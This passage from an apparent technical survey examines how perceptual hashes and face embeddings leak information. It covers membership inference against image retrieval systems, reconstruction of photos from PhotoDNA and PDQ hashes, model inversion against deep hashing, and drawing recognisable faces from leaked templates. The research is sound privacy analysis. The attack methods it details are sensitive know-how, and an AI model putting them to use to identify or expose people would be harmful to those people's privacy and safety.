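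The number of false links grows with the size of both databases. Two databases of a million portraits each allow a trillion comparisons, so exact NeuralHash matching would produce about 570 false links. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a single collection of a million portraits, 0.06% would share a NeuralHash with a clearly different picture, rising to 5.46% in a collection of 100 million.

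Some services deliberately offer linkage. The C2PA standard attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a media file, but uploading the file to a website often removes the record. Kazempourradi and colleagues studied fingerprints that let anyone with a copy of the picture find the missing record. This is useful for checking a news photo, but it may also let a stranger with a copy of a private photo find out where it came from and how it was edited.

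Embeddings can also be used to match a known photo, because the same network gives the same photo the same numbers. Face templates can even link different photos of one person.

### Membership in a stored collection

Researchers use "membership" for three different questions about a photo: whether its hash is on a list, whether a stored collection contains it or its embedding, and whether a developer used it to train an encoder, the network that computes embeddings. A lookup is enough to answer the first question, and also the second if the attacker has the stored embeddings and can run the same encoder on the photo.

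More often, the attacker can only use a service that searches the collection. In a retrieval system, a program uses embeddings to find relevant images in a private database, then passes them to a model that answers a question or draws a picture. *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) gives the example of someone trying to find out whether a clinic's system contains a particular patient's scan. It tests the simplest approach, in which the attacker submits the image and asks whether it is identical to any retrieved image, in its original or an altered form. The attacker doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

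The task is harder if the service accepts only text. *ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches for text requests whose embeddings are close to the test photo's, so that the system will probably retrieve the photo if its database contains it. It then measures how closely the system's output resembles the photo. The attack needs the photo, four requests and normally the system's embedding model, which is often a public version of CLIP, but it remained effective with a weaker substitute.

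Across six image generators and question-answering models, the attack had an AUROC above 80%. The AUROC is the probability that a random photo from the database (a member) scores higher than a random photo outside it (a non-member), and guessing gives 50%. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of non-members, the attack found about 50% of members.

Their analysis also shows what limits such an attack. If the system doesn't retrieve the photo, its output is the same as if the photo weren't in the database. The share of members found is therefore

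TPR = ρ × h + (1 − ρ) × FPR

where TPR is the true-positive rate, ρ is the chance that the requests retrieve a member, h is the share of retrieved members that the attack then flags, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Since h can't exceed 1, finding 50% of members at a false-positive rate of 5% requires ρ to be at least 47%. An operator who made it harder to retrieve one particular picture would lower this limit, however well the attacker scored the outputs.

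### Membership in an encoder's training data

A trained encoder doesn't contain a list of its training photos, so an attacker has to infer from its embeddings whether a photo was among them. *EncoderMI* (2021) introduced the first such test for image encoders trained by contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same photo, such as two different crops. These embeddings are slightly more similar for photos the encoder was trained on than for new ones. The attacker therefore makes several altered versions of a photo, computes their embeddings and checks whether they are unusually similar.

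*EncoderMI* reports high accuracy on encoders trained for the study and on one real-world encoder. Stopping training earlier reduced the leak but also made the encoder less useful. Later researchers extended the idea to networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, by comparing the embeddings of different parts of one image. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) found that for some contrastive encoders the embedding alone is enough, without comparing altered versions of the image.

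A face recognition model may have been trained on other photos of a person but not on the one being tested. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) therefore separates tests for a photo from tests for a person when it reviews earlier work. One test for individual photos, by DeAlcala and colleagues, reached up to 90% accuracy on three face recognition models. It uses values from the network's inner layers, which an outsider who sees only embeddings or match scores doesn't have.

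CLIP learns from pictures with captions, so researchers can test whether it remembers something that the caption doesn't mention. Jayaraman and colleagues (2024) called this "déjà vu" memorisation. As *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) and *Captured by Captions* (2025) describe it, their test has four steps:

1. Take the caption of a training photo and compute its embedding.
2. Find the pictures in a separate public collection whose embeddings are closest to it.
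3. Check how many objects from the training photo also appear in those pictures, including objects the caption doesn't mention.
4. Repeat this with a reference model that never saw the photo, and subtract its score.

If the caption is "a birthday party", both models may find pictures with a cake, because parties often have one. A dog that appears only in the first model's results is better evidence that the model has memorised the photo. The reference model is a baseline, as the average face is for reconstruction.

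The test measures how much a model remembers about photos that the researcher already knows were in the training data. It needs a suitable reference model, which an outsider with one photo would rarely have. *Captured by Captions* also objects that the test counts only objects, ignoring details such as their arrangement, and that it needs a public collection similar to the training data. It proposes CLIPMem, a measure that works directly on the model's embeddings. Jayaraman and colleagues reduced memorisation only by making the model less useful, whereas *Captured by Captions* found no such trade-off.

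### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers usually measure accuracy on a test set in which half the photos are members, meaning they were in the training data or database, but members may be rare in practice. Suppose someone tests 1,000 photos, of which 10 are members. The table compares two invented tests with the result of Zhang and colleagues.

| Test | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Accuracy on an even mix | Photos flagged out of 1,000 |
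|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, equally often wrong on both groups | 90% | 10% | 90% | 9 members, 99 others |
| Invented, flags a photo only when nearly certain | 10% | 0.1% | 55% | 1 member, 1 other |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 50% | 5% | about 72% | 5 members, about 50 others |

The test with 90% accuracy is wrong about 92% of the photos it flags, while the test with 55% accuracy is wrong about only half of those it flags. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it gives the same weight to a missed member and a false alarm. AUROC has a similar weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all non-members.

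The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is therefore more informative, and a false-positive rate of 5% isn't low if members are rare. But even a weak test can be a real threat to privacy when the attacker already has a strong reason to suspect one particular photo. If the chance that the photo is a member was 50% beforehand, a positive result from the attack by Zhang and colleagues raises it to about 91%, because the attack flags members ten times as often as non-members.

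## Testing what a perceptual hash reveals about an unseen photo

A stranger who gets hold of a list of hashes usually has no candidate photos to test, so they must work from the hashes alone. Some researchers have trained a classifier, a program that guesses one property of the photo, such as whether it shows a person. Others have trained a network to redraw the whole photo. Both methods need many pairs of photos and hashes to learn from, which anyone who can run the hash program can make from a public photo collection.

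### Guessing a property of the photo

To test for attribute inference, researchers hash a collection of labelled photos, train a classifier on only the hashes and labels, and count how often it correctly labels new hashes.

Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai (2019) ran this test on PhotoDNA in *Privacy Verification of PhotoDNA Based on Machine Learning*. Their classifier was right 57.20% of the time, and they concluded that PhotoDNA resists such attacks. Microsoft collaborated on the study, according to Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA*.

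The abstract doesn't give the number of classes, and the conclusion depends on it. With two equally common classes, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the classifier's 57.20% accuracy would be barely better. With ten, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and 57.20% would indicate a serious leak.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how large the difference is. If there are k equally common classes and the classifier is right with probability a, the hash reveals at least

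log₂ k − H(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(k − 1)

bits about the class, where H(a) = −a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a). For an accuracy of 57.20%, this gives 0.015 bits with two classes and 0.98 bits with ten. Naming one of two classes takes 1 bit and naming one of ten takes 3.32, so the same accuracy could mean that the hash reveals almost nothing or nearly a third of the answer.

Even the lower figure could matter to someone who appears on a list many times. Suppose an attacker has the hashes of 20 photos of one person and can guess the person's sex from each hash with 57.2% accuracy. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of the 20 guesses would be right about 74% of the time. Photos of one person tend to resemble each other, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

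Struppek and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about NeuralHash. They trained a classifier on its 96-bit codes, and according to Hawkes and colleagues, the classifier was right for up to 52% of the hashes in certain classes and categories. Bhatia and Meng (2022) could also tell from NeuralHash codes what kind of object a photo showed.

One group took its 52% as evidence of a leak, while Nadeem and colleagues took their 57.20% as evidence of safety. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 57.20% is the accuracy across all of Nadeem and colleagues' hashes, whereas 52% is the best result for particular classes. A high figure for one class can also be misleading, because a classifier that answers "dog" for every hash labels every dog correctly. To interpret the figure, readers need to know how often the classifier gave the same answer for other photos.

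Apple trained NeuralHash's network to give similar-looking photos similar embeddings, and features that make two photos look similar often reveal something about their subject. PhotoDNA apparently records where a picture has edges, and edges alone may not distinguish a dog from a sheep. A 96-bit NeuralHash code may therefore reveal more about a photo's subject than a PhotoDNA hash twelve times as long. Only a test of both hashes on the same photos, with the same classes and classifier, could show whether it does.

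If a classifier does clearly better than guessing on new photos, the hash must contain information about the property. A failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better classifier, or one trained on more photos, might still succeed. The result of Nadeem and colleagues therefore can't establish that PhotoDNA resists classifiers in general, even if they used only two classes.

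### Drawing thumbnails from PhotoDNA

Microsoft claimed more broadly that a PhotoDNA hash "cannot be used to recreate an image". In 2021, after someone leaked a compiled copy of the PhotoDNA program, Athalye tested this claim with a network called Ribosome, which turns the 144 numbers of a PhotoDNA hash into a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Athalye needed to run PhotoDNA on many photos, but didn't need to know how it works.

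Athalye trained four versions of the network on different photos to see how much the prior mattered. The first learned from the CelebA portraits, the second from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the third from 100,000 pictures posted on Reddit, some of them from adult forums. The fourth learned from a mixture of all three. Each version then had to redraw photos it hadn't trained on, including photos from the other collections.

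The training pictures strongly affected the reconstructions. The version trained on portraits reconstructed portraits well but tended to draw faces whatever the photo showed. The Reddit pictures included many "image unavailable" placeholders, and traces of these appeared in some reconstructions. But the version trained on everyday scenes could still redraw a portrait, and the version trained on the mixture did well on all kinds of photos. Athalye describes the results as "thumbnail-quality" and says rough body shapes and faces can be recovered.

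Athalye chose most of the published examples by hand for their quality and variety, and added five random ones from COCO to show how the network does on average. Athalye gives no similarity scores or baseline. The examples therefore don't show how often the method works, but a few good reconstructions of unseen photos are enough to contradict a claim that nobody can recreate an image from a hash.

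Reconstructions also weaken the conclusion of Nadeem and colleagues. If a reconstruction correctly shows a person standing on the left, the hash reveals that the photo contains a person and where they are. The hash leaks any attribute that a viewer can reliably read from a reconstruction, even if a particular classifier failed to detect it.

### Hawkes's attack on four hashes

Hawkes and colleagues tested whether someone with little money could do the same to the hashes that services use today. They attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and aHash, a very simple hash that shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels and writes a 1 for each pixel that is brighter than average. They adopted the method Nick Locascio had used to attack aHash in 2018.

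The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. One generates a picture from a hash, and the other learns to distinguish these pictures from real photos. The first network is also trained to keep its output close to the original pixels. Hawkes and colleagues used Pix2Pix, a GAN that translates one kind of picture into another, so they drew each hash as a small square of black and white pixels, or grey pixels for PhotoDNA, and had the network translate it into a portrait.

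They trained it on 1,000 portraits from CelebA, going through them 500 times. This took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. They report that the reconstructions show hair colour, hair length, face shape and something of the background. Judging by eye, they thought the PhotoDNA reconstructions were the best, while the PDQ ones looked smooth and realistic but were further from the original faces.

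The table shows the average share of hash bits that matched between the reconstructions and the originals, measured with three different hashes.

| Hash the attack started from | Equal aHash bits | Equal PDQ bits | Equal NeuralHash bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.40% | 57.70% | 68.06% |
| PDQ | 65.59% | 54.80% | 59.90% |
| NeuralHash | 71.42% | 53.18% | 72.63% |
| PhotoDNA | 86.96% | 61.26% | 73.89% |

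The 54.80% for PDQ is barely above the 50% expected of unrelated photos. It looks even weaker beside the aHash row, because pictures generated from 64-bit aHashes matched the originals' PDQ hashes better than pictures generated from the 256-bit PDQ hashes themselves.

The network's input was the original photo's 256-bit PDQ hash. If it had made full use of that input, its output would have had almost the same hash. Instead, the two hashes differed in about 116 bits on average and 78 in the best case. The recommended threshold for a match is 31, so Take It Down wouldn't treat even the best reconstruction as a copy of the original.

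The best case is unlikely to be pure luck, though. If the bits were random and independent, two unrelated photos would differ in 78 bits or fewer less than once in a billion comparisons. Some of the agreement may come from the common layout of celebrity portraits, and some probably comes from the hash. But the network clearly left most of the information in the hash unused. The experiment therefore isn't evidence of a detailed reconstruction from PDQ, and it doesn't set an upper limit on what a better attack could achieve.

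Similar caution applies to the aHash column. An aHash code is an 8 by 8 black-and-white picture, so a score of 96.40% means only that the network reproduced the light and dark areas it was given. The 71.42% for NeuralHash is harder to explain this way, because a NeuralHash bit doesn't correspond to a place in the picture. But part of that score may come from the layout most portraits share, with a light face in the middle and hair around it.

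Hair colour is also doubtful, because PDQ turns the picture to grey in its first step and the hash can at most indicate whether hair is light or dark. Red hair in a reconstruction is a guess based on the portraits used to train the network. Training used only 1,000 portraits and passed through them 500 times, so the network may also have memorised some of the faces and reused parts of them.

### Madden's failure, and an earlier version that reported success

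Madden and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a network to reconstruct 64 by 64 pixel pictures from PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash codes, using handwritten digits (MNIST), celebrity portraits (CelebA) and varied photos of animals and vehicles (STL-10). The STL-10 photos were so difficult that the researchers had to convert them to black and white to get any usable results. The table shows the average SSIM between the reconstructions and the originals.

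| Hash | Length in bits | Digits | Portraits | Varied photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 | not given | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Longer hashes consistently gave better reconstructions, and sets of similar pictures gave better ones than sets of varied photos. Even the best reconstructed portraits were too vague to match to the right faces. Madden and colleagues conclude that the hashes protect privacy well enough in practice, and that shorter hashes are preferable.

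Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an earlier version of the same work, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (June 2024). They write in the abstract that "original images can be reconstructed from the hash bits" and that this raises significant privacy concerns. In the introduction, they add that reconstruction is possible for all three hashes if the attacker has enough information about the context.

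Both versions describe almost the same method, in which the same type of network draws 64 by 64 pixel pictures and learns by minimising the squared error. The later version emphasises how varied the photos are, and its test of success is whether someone could recognise the face. Part of the contradiction therefore comes from different standards, since a network can reconstruct a blurred face with roughly the right lighting without revealing who the person is.

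The later version also discounts Athalye's result, claiming that Athalye used only CelebA portraits and overlooked that the faces couldn't be told apart. The first claim is wrong, since Athalye also trained on everyday scenes and Reddit pictures and showed reconstructions of both. The second is fair on the question of identity, because Athalye never tested whether anyone could recognise the people.

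Madden and colleagues' own data also suggest that the PhotoDNA hashes helped their network with varied photos, and that the NeuralHash codes didn't. When they flipped 30% of the hash bits at random, the SSIM for varied photos fell from 0.41 to 0.21 with PhotoDNA, but rose slightly from 0.14 to 0.17 with NeuralHash. A network that ignored the hash would have scored about the same with or without the flipped bits.

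### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Neither experiment can show what a well-equipped attacker would recover. Hawkes and colleagues used a model that makes realistic faces, but they trained it on very few photos. They also had no baseline, so it is hard to tell what came from the hash. Madden and colleagues trained a small network with plain squared error, which favours a blurred average when many different photos fit the hash. That happens most often with varied photos, so their failure on STL-10 could come from the training method as much as from the hash.

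A better experiment would give both sides a fair chance:

1. Choose three sets of test photos: portraits, varied scenes, and clothed people in many poses and places. The last set is closer to what Take It Down receives than celebrity portraits are.
2. Train a large, modern image generator on a separate and much bigger set of photos with their hashes, so that it draws several possible originals for each hash.
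3. Train a second copy in exactly the same way, but with the hashes shuffled, so that each photo comes with the hash of another. This copy can learn only what photos generally look like.
4. Hash the pictures that the first generator draws and check that they nearly match the hash it started from. If they don't, the attack has left information unused and a poor result says little about the hash.
5. Ask volunteers who haven't seen the originals to describe the pose, the number of people and the setting in each drawn picture, and have a face recognition system look for the right person among many others.
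6. Subtract the shuffled copy's scores.

If the first generator did no better than the shuffled copy even after passing step 4, Madden and colleagues would be right that the hashes are safe in practice, at least for those photos. If it found the right person much more often than the shuffled copy did, Hawkes and colleagues would be right that services should treat hashes almost as carefully as the photos themselves. A result in between seems most likely, with pose and layout well above the baseline and identity close to it. This is largely because pose and layout depend on the coarse arrangement of light and dark, which these hashes store.

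### Recovering shapes from PhotoDNA by calculation

For PhotoDNA, there is now evidence that doesn't depend on a trained network. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first mathematical description of a function, called Alleged PhotoDNA, that produces the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images.

They found that it is piecewise linear. This means that the possible pictures fall into regions, and within each region every number in the hash is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If s is the list of pixel values and h the hash, then within a region

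h = A · s + b

where A is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Anyone who knows A and b can treat the hash as a set of 144 equations and look for pictures that satisfy them.

A hash gives far fewer equations than the photo has pixels, so many pictures fit it, and an attacker can choose the plainest one. For example, a hash of a row of four pixels might store only the brightness of the left half minus that of the right half. For the row 200, 180, 60, 40, that number is 380 − 100 = 280. Many other rows also give 280, including some with large jumps between neighbouring pixels. The one that stays closest to a medium grey of 128 is 198, 198, 58, 58. Like the original, it is light on the left and dark on the right, and it lacks only the finer differences within each half.

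Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes of images from their hashes, which they say disproves Microsoft's claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible. They used two techniques. Quadratic programming, a standard method, finds the picture with the smallest squared deviation among those that satisfy a set of linear equations. Gradient-based optimisation improves a picture step by step by calculating how each pixel affects the hash. Their attacks take seconds or minutes on a laptop, compared with the 86 hours of training that Hawkes and colleagues needed.

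This method doesn't learn from example photos, so the shapes it recovers can't come from memorised celebrity faces. It does assume, for example, that neighbouring pixels are similar, but that holds for almost any photo. Deryck and colleagues tested their attacks on a large and varied set of images, which makes it hard to argue that PhotoDNA hashes of varied photos reveal nothing meaningful.

The recovered detail is limited, however. A PhotoDNA hash has only 144 numbers, as many as a 12 by 12 greyscale thumbnail has pixels. It contains no colour information, because it depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A bright red pixel (255, 0, 0), a bright blue one (0, 0, 255) and a dark grey one (85, 85, 85) all sum to 255, so swapping one for another leaves the hash unchanged. Any colour in a picture that Ribosome or the GAN generates from a PhotoDNA hash must therefore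 come from the training photos.

### The same idea applied to PDQ

Deryck and colleagues analysed PhotoDNA, but a similar calculation should work on PDQ, because converting a photo to grey, shrinking it and applying the DCT are all linear steps. Only the last step, which compares each wave strength with the median, discards the actual values. Each bit shows whether a wave is in the stronger or weaker half, with negative strengths counted as weak.

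The row of four pixels shows how far this gets. Its DCT strengths, leaving out overall brightness, were 137, 0 and −35, and its code was 100. An attacker who has only the code knows that the slowest wave is above the median and the other two are not. Slow waves usually have the largest strengths in photos, so the attacker might guess +100 for the first wave and ignore the others. Reversing the DCT with this guess and adding a medium grey of 128 gives

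x[m] = 128 + √(2/4) · 100 · cos((2m + 1)π / 8)

which is 193, 155, 101 and 63 for the four pixels. The original row was 200, 180, 60 and 40. The guess has the wrong contrast but shows correctly that the row gets darker from left to right, and it involved no training.

A real PDQ hash has 256 bits covering 16 waves in each direction, so it would give a much more complicated pattern of light and dark. The fastest of these waves has stripes about a sixteenth of the picture's width. In a portrait where the head takes up half the width, about eight stripes fit across the head, which is enough to place the hair and the edges of the face. In a full-length photo, the head might take up a tenth of the width, so fewer than two stripes would fit.

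This calculation probably understates what an attacker could learn, because a generator trained on real photos could combine the same bits with patterns from its training data. But it does show that even without a neural network, PDQ hashes reveal roughly where a picture is light and dark.

### Deep hashing and the people in the training data

Hashes computed by neural networks carry another risk if the network learned from private photos. Some image search systems use deep hashing, in which a network turns each photo into a short binary code so that photos of the same person or thing get similar codes. During training, the codes for each person cluster around a central code. In *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used these centres to generate images of the faces of people in the training data, without having any of their photos or hashes.

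Their attacker can submit photos to the system and see the resulting codes, and has a public collection of other people's faces. The attack has three main stages:

1. The attacker submits the public faces and groups the codes. Even strangers' faces tend to get codes near the centres, so the groups show roughly where the centres are.
2. The attacker labels each public face with its nearest centre and trains a diffusion model on them, which is a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model learns what kind of face belongs to each centre.
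3. For each centre, the model draws 40 faces. The attacker keeps the five that fit the centre best and refines them further.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether a face recognition network identified each drawn face as the intended person. With 64-bit codes and 100 private people from CelebA, it did for 79.6% of the faces. The attack still reached 22.8% when they replaced the estimated centres with random ones, so the 1% expected from picking one of 100 people at random is too low a baseline. One reason is that they matched the centres to the real people in the most favourable way before scoring, which also helps random centres.

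The difference of about 57 percentage points is still strong evidence of a leak. The attack did worse when the public faces came from a different collection from the private ones, reaching 56.0% on a set of public figures. Accuracy also varied with code length. It was 40.0% at 16 bits, 64.4% at 32, 79.6% at 64 and 72.2% at 128. The drop at 128 bits may come from worse estimates of the centres, which were off by 7.9 bits on average, compared with 2.4 at 64 bits. Better estimates might reverse the drop, so it doesn't mean that longer codes are safer.

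Unlike the attacks on PDQ and PhotoDNA, this one draws a typical face for someone in the training data rather than reconstructing a particular photo from its hash. PDQ has no training data to reveal. NeuralHash does, but Apple designed it to recognise copies of a picture, so the hashes of different photos of one person shouldn't cluster around a common centre in the same way. The result is much more relevant to a company that trains its own hash on customers' faces and lets outsiders query it.

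### What a rough shape reveals about an intimate photo

The attacks so far suggest that a stranger with the teenager's PDQ hash could recover a coarse pattern of light and dark. This might show where the person is in the frame, whether the photo is a close-up, and perhaps their pose or whether someone else is there. A PhotoDNA hash is longer and would give clearer shapes. Nobody has shown that a stranger could recognise the person from either hash.

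Experiments on celebrity portraits may be a poor guide to intimate photos. CelebA faces nearly all have the same pose and position, so these experiments can't show whether a hash reveals a pose. Hawkes and colleagues expect their attack to work on whole bodies because image generators draw bodies as well as faces. But a good generator can draw a convincing body in any pose, so the attack also depends on whether the hash contains enough information to identify the pose in the photo. PDQ and PhotoDNA keep coarse shapes, so pose may be easier to recover than a face, especially if the person fills most of the frame.

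Even a vague shape can be sensitive when the attacker already knows something about the photo or the person in it. If a file name or leaked record connects a hash on Take It Down's list to a particular teenager, the attacker knows who the picture shows and what kind of picture it is, and the rough shape adds to that. Someone who knows the teenager might also recognise a distinctive room or an unusual pose.

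A sharper reconstruction could do harm even if the generator had made up most of it. If someone shared it as the teenager's own picture, the teenager could disprove the claim only by showing the original.

NCMEC's promise that nobody can reverse engineer images from the hashes is therefore accurate if it means that nobody can recover the exact photo. No published attack on PDQ has produced a recognisable likeness of an unknown person. But a user would be wrong to take the promise to mean that the hash reveals nothing about how the photo looks.

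Hawkes and colleagues advise people to report a photo only if they are sure it is online or have serious reasons to think someone will soon upload it to a participating platform. By that test, a teenager whose blackmailer is threatening to post a photo should report it. The advice matters more for someone who once sent a photo to a partner they still trust. Reporting it would speed up removal if the photo ever got out, but it would also put a lasting record of the photo, its hash, on a list that many companies can see, and methods for extracting information from hashes may improve.

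## Testing whether a face embedding gives back the person

A PDQ hash depends on where a picture is light and dark, so two different photos of one person usually get unrelated hashes. A face embedding should be nearly the same for both photos. This makes it the hardest representation to defend, because it is designed to keep the identifying information that an attacker wants. A company can make a perceptual hash coarser and still find copies with it, but it would have no use for a face embedding that no longer identified people.

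### How training keeps identity

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, reviewed face encoders published since 2015 and found that most of them use variants of one training rule. During training, each person in the training set has a direction of their own, and the network learns to point every photo of that person in that direction. In a common version of the rule, the penalty for one photo is

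L = −log( e^(s · cos θ_y) / Σ e^(s · cos θ_j) ), summed over all people j

where θ_j is the angle between the photo's embedding and the direction of person j, y is the person in the photo, and s is a scale factor.

Suppose there are only two people, Anna and Ben, and s is 10. A well-lit photo of Anna has a cosine of 0.6 with Anna's direction and 0.5 with Ben's, so the penalty is 0.31. A photo of her with a shadow across the face has a cosine of 0.5 with Anna's direction and 0.6 with Ben's, so the penalty is 1.31. Training changes the network until the shadow makes less difference. Over millions of photos, the network learns to discard most of what varies between pictures of one person, such as pose and lighting, and to keep what distinguishes people. This also works for people it has never seen, so a service can enrol new users without retraining.

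### Finding a person without drawing a face

Suppose the dating site and the patients' forum in the earlier example stored face templates instead of PDQ hashes. Even if the user uploaded a different portrait to each site, someone with both databases could link the two accounts, provided the sites used the same encoder. Someone with only the forum's database could try to identify the patient without reconstructing a picture, by running the encoder on named portraits from public profiles and looking for one whose embedding is close to the patient's template.

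The number of wrong candidates is the size of the gallery times the false-match rate. In a gallery of 10 million people, a system that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers returns about ten wrong people per search, plus the right one if they are in the gallery and the system recognises them.

| False-match rate | Wrong candidates among 10 million people | Wrong candidates among 50,000 people |
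|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.05 |

Ten wrong candidates do little to hide the right person, who will often have the highest score. A forum post that mentions a town of 50,000 people rules out almost all the others. Linking whole databases is harder. If each site had a million members, comparing every member of one with every member of the other would give about a million false links. If 10,000 people used both sites, at most 1% of the links would be correct.

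Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated that four open-source encoders reach a false match rate of one in a million at cosine similarity thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55. If the embeddings of strangers pointed in random directions, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, and a threshold of 0.21 would be enough. The real thresholds are much higher because some strangers look alike, which makes the closest pairs far closer than chance predicts, as with PDQ.

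### Why separate encoders don't prevent linking

If the two sites use different encoders, nobody can compare their templates directly. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as one reason why people once considered embeddings privacy-preserving. But an example with embeddings of two numbers shows that this protection is weak.

| Photo | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
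| Anna | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Ben | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |

Anna's embeddings from the two encoders have a cosine similarity of 0, as if they belonged to unrelated people. But the similarity between Anna and Ben is 0.96 with either encoder, because the second encoder only rotates all the embeddings by the same angle. Anyone who has both encoders' embeddings of a few photos can work out the rule, which is to swap the two numbers and change the sign of the second.

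Real encoders come close to this. Kim and colleagues build on an earlier attack whose developers found that well-trained face encoders largely agree on how similar any two faces are. A small network can therefore learn to translate one encoder's templates into another's.

### Drawing a face from a template

The same translation lets an attacker turn a template into a portrait. Some image generators take a face embedding as input and draw pictures of that person, but they understand the embeddings of only one encoder. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, therefore trained a map from the target system's embeddings to those the generator understands. Their method has four steps:

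1. Collect public portraits of other people. They used 90% of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces.
2. Compute two embeddings of each portrait, one with the target system and one with the encoder that the generator was built for.
3. Train a network of only three layers to turn the first embedding into the second, by minimising the squared difference.
4. Put the leaked template through this network and let the generator draw faces from the result.

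The attacker needs the leaked template and black-box access to the encoder, but no photo of the person. One pass through the training portraits took three hours on a single graphics card, and generating a face took 2.6 seconds.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 portraits of people who were not in the map's training data. They generated five faces per template and counted how often four other face recognition systems accepted them as the right person. Each system was set to wrongly accept 1% of strangers. For comparison, they fed the leaked templates into the generator without the map.

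| Target encoder | Type | Accepted without the map | Accepted with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | ordinary | 7.5% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | ordinary | 6.2% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP | "privacy-preserving" | 5.6% | 84.4% |
| HFCF | "privacy-preserving" | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| PartialFace | "privacy-preserving" | 5.5% | 83.9% |
| MinusFace | "privacy-preserving" | 5.3% | 67.6% |

The four "privacy-preserving" models offered little or no protection. According to Han and colleagues, most such models hide the face's appearance in the input picture but leave the embedding unprotected. That may help if someone intercepts the picture on its way to the encoder. But the embedding still has to identify the person, so a leaked embedding is about as revealing as one from an ordinary model.

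An older attack, MAP2V, did much worse in the same test, reaching only 28.0% against HFCF and 20.2% against MinusFace. A developer who had tested only against MAP2V might have concluded that both designs worked.

Wang and colleagues also found that special designs didn't help. When the attacker had full knowledge of the encoder, FaceNet, an ordinary model and the oldest of the four tested, resisted best. On LFW, a set of everyday photos, the reconstructions matched other photos of the same person 74.5% of the time for FaceNet, 84.4% for PartialFace, 92.9% for DCTDP and 94.7% for ArcFace, a widely used ordinary encoder.

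The acceptance rates behind these averages differ widely between the systems used to check the faces. For IRSE50, one system accepted 99.2% of the generated faces and another accepted 65.7%. The baseline is also several times higher than the 1% expected from the setting, perhaps because the generator produces typical, well-lit portraits that resemble many of the test photos.

### How lenient the usual threshold is

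At a false-acceptance rate of 1%, a drawn face succeeds if it is closer to the target than about 99 out of 100 strangers are. In the gallery of 10 million, 100,000 strangers would also pass. Narrowing a group to a hundredth of its size takes about 6.6 bits of information, while singling out one person among everyone alive takes about 33. Success at this setting shows that the drawn face resembles the person, but not that anyone could identify them from it.

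Some tests set the threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects true matches, which can be similarly lenient. For an ArcFace model in *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), this threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.105, or an angle of 84 degrees. Unrelated embeddings are about 90 degrees apart. If strangers' embeddings pointed in random directions, roughly one in 115 would pass.

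Wang and colleagues set their thresholds by the same method and measured the resulting baseline, the rate at which randomly generated faces pass as the target. For DCTDP, it was 4.2% on celebrity portraits but only 0.2% on LFW. The generator was trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits, so its random faces probably resembled those test photos more.

### Stricter thresholds and other photos of the person

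A reconstruction may match the photo behind the template because it reproduces something peculiar to that photo. To find the person, an attacker needs it to match their other photos too. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, tested both kinds of match at false-acceptance rates of 1% and 0.1%. Their attack uses separate networks to draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another to combine them into a face. The table shows the results for ArcFace templates when a different system, ElasticFace, compared the faces.

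| Test photos | Compared with | Accepted at 1% | Accepted at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | the original photo | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| LFW | other photos of the person | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| AgeDB | the original photo | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| AgeDB | other photos of the person | 44.6% | 24.9% |

On LFW, the stricter threshold made little difference. AgeDB is much harder because it contains photos of people taken up to about 50 years apart. But real photos of one person taken decades apart also match less reliably, so part of the drop is not due to the reconstruction. A test should therefore include the original photo as an upper limit. The 24.9% match rate is still about 250 times the rate for strangers.

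The results depend on the face-recognition system used for checking at the stricter threshold too. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also started from ArcFace templates and used three differently built systems to compare the reconstructions with the original photos. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%, they accepted 65%, 44% and 28% of the faces on LFW, but only 10%, 2% and 1% on AgeDB. A low rate can mean that the reconstruction is specific to the encoder it came from, or that the checking system recognises difficult photos poorly. The 1% rate would be reassuring only if the same system reliably recognised the real photos.

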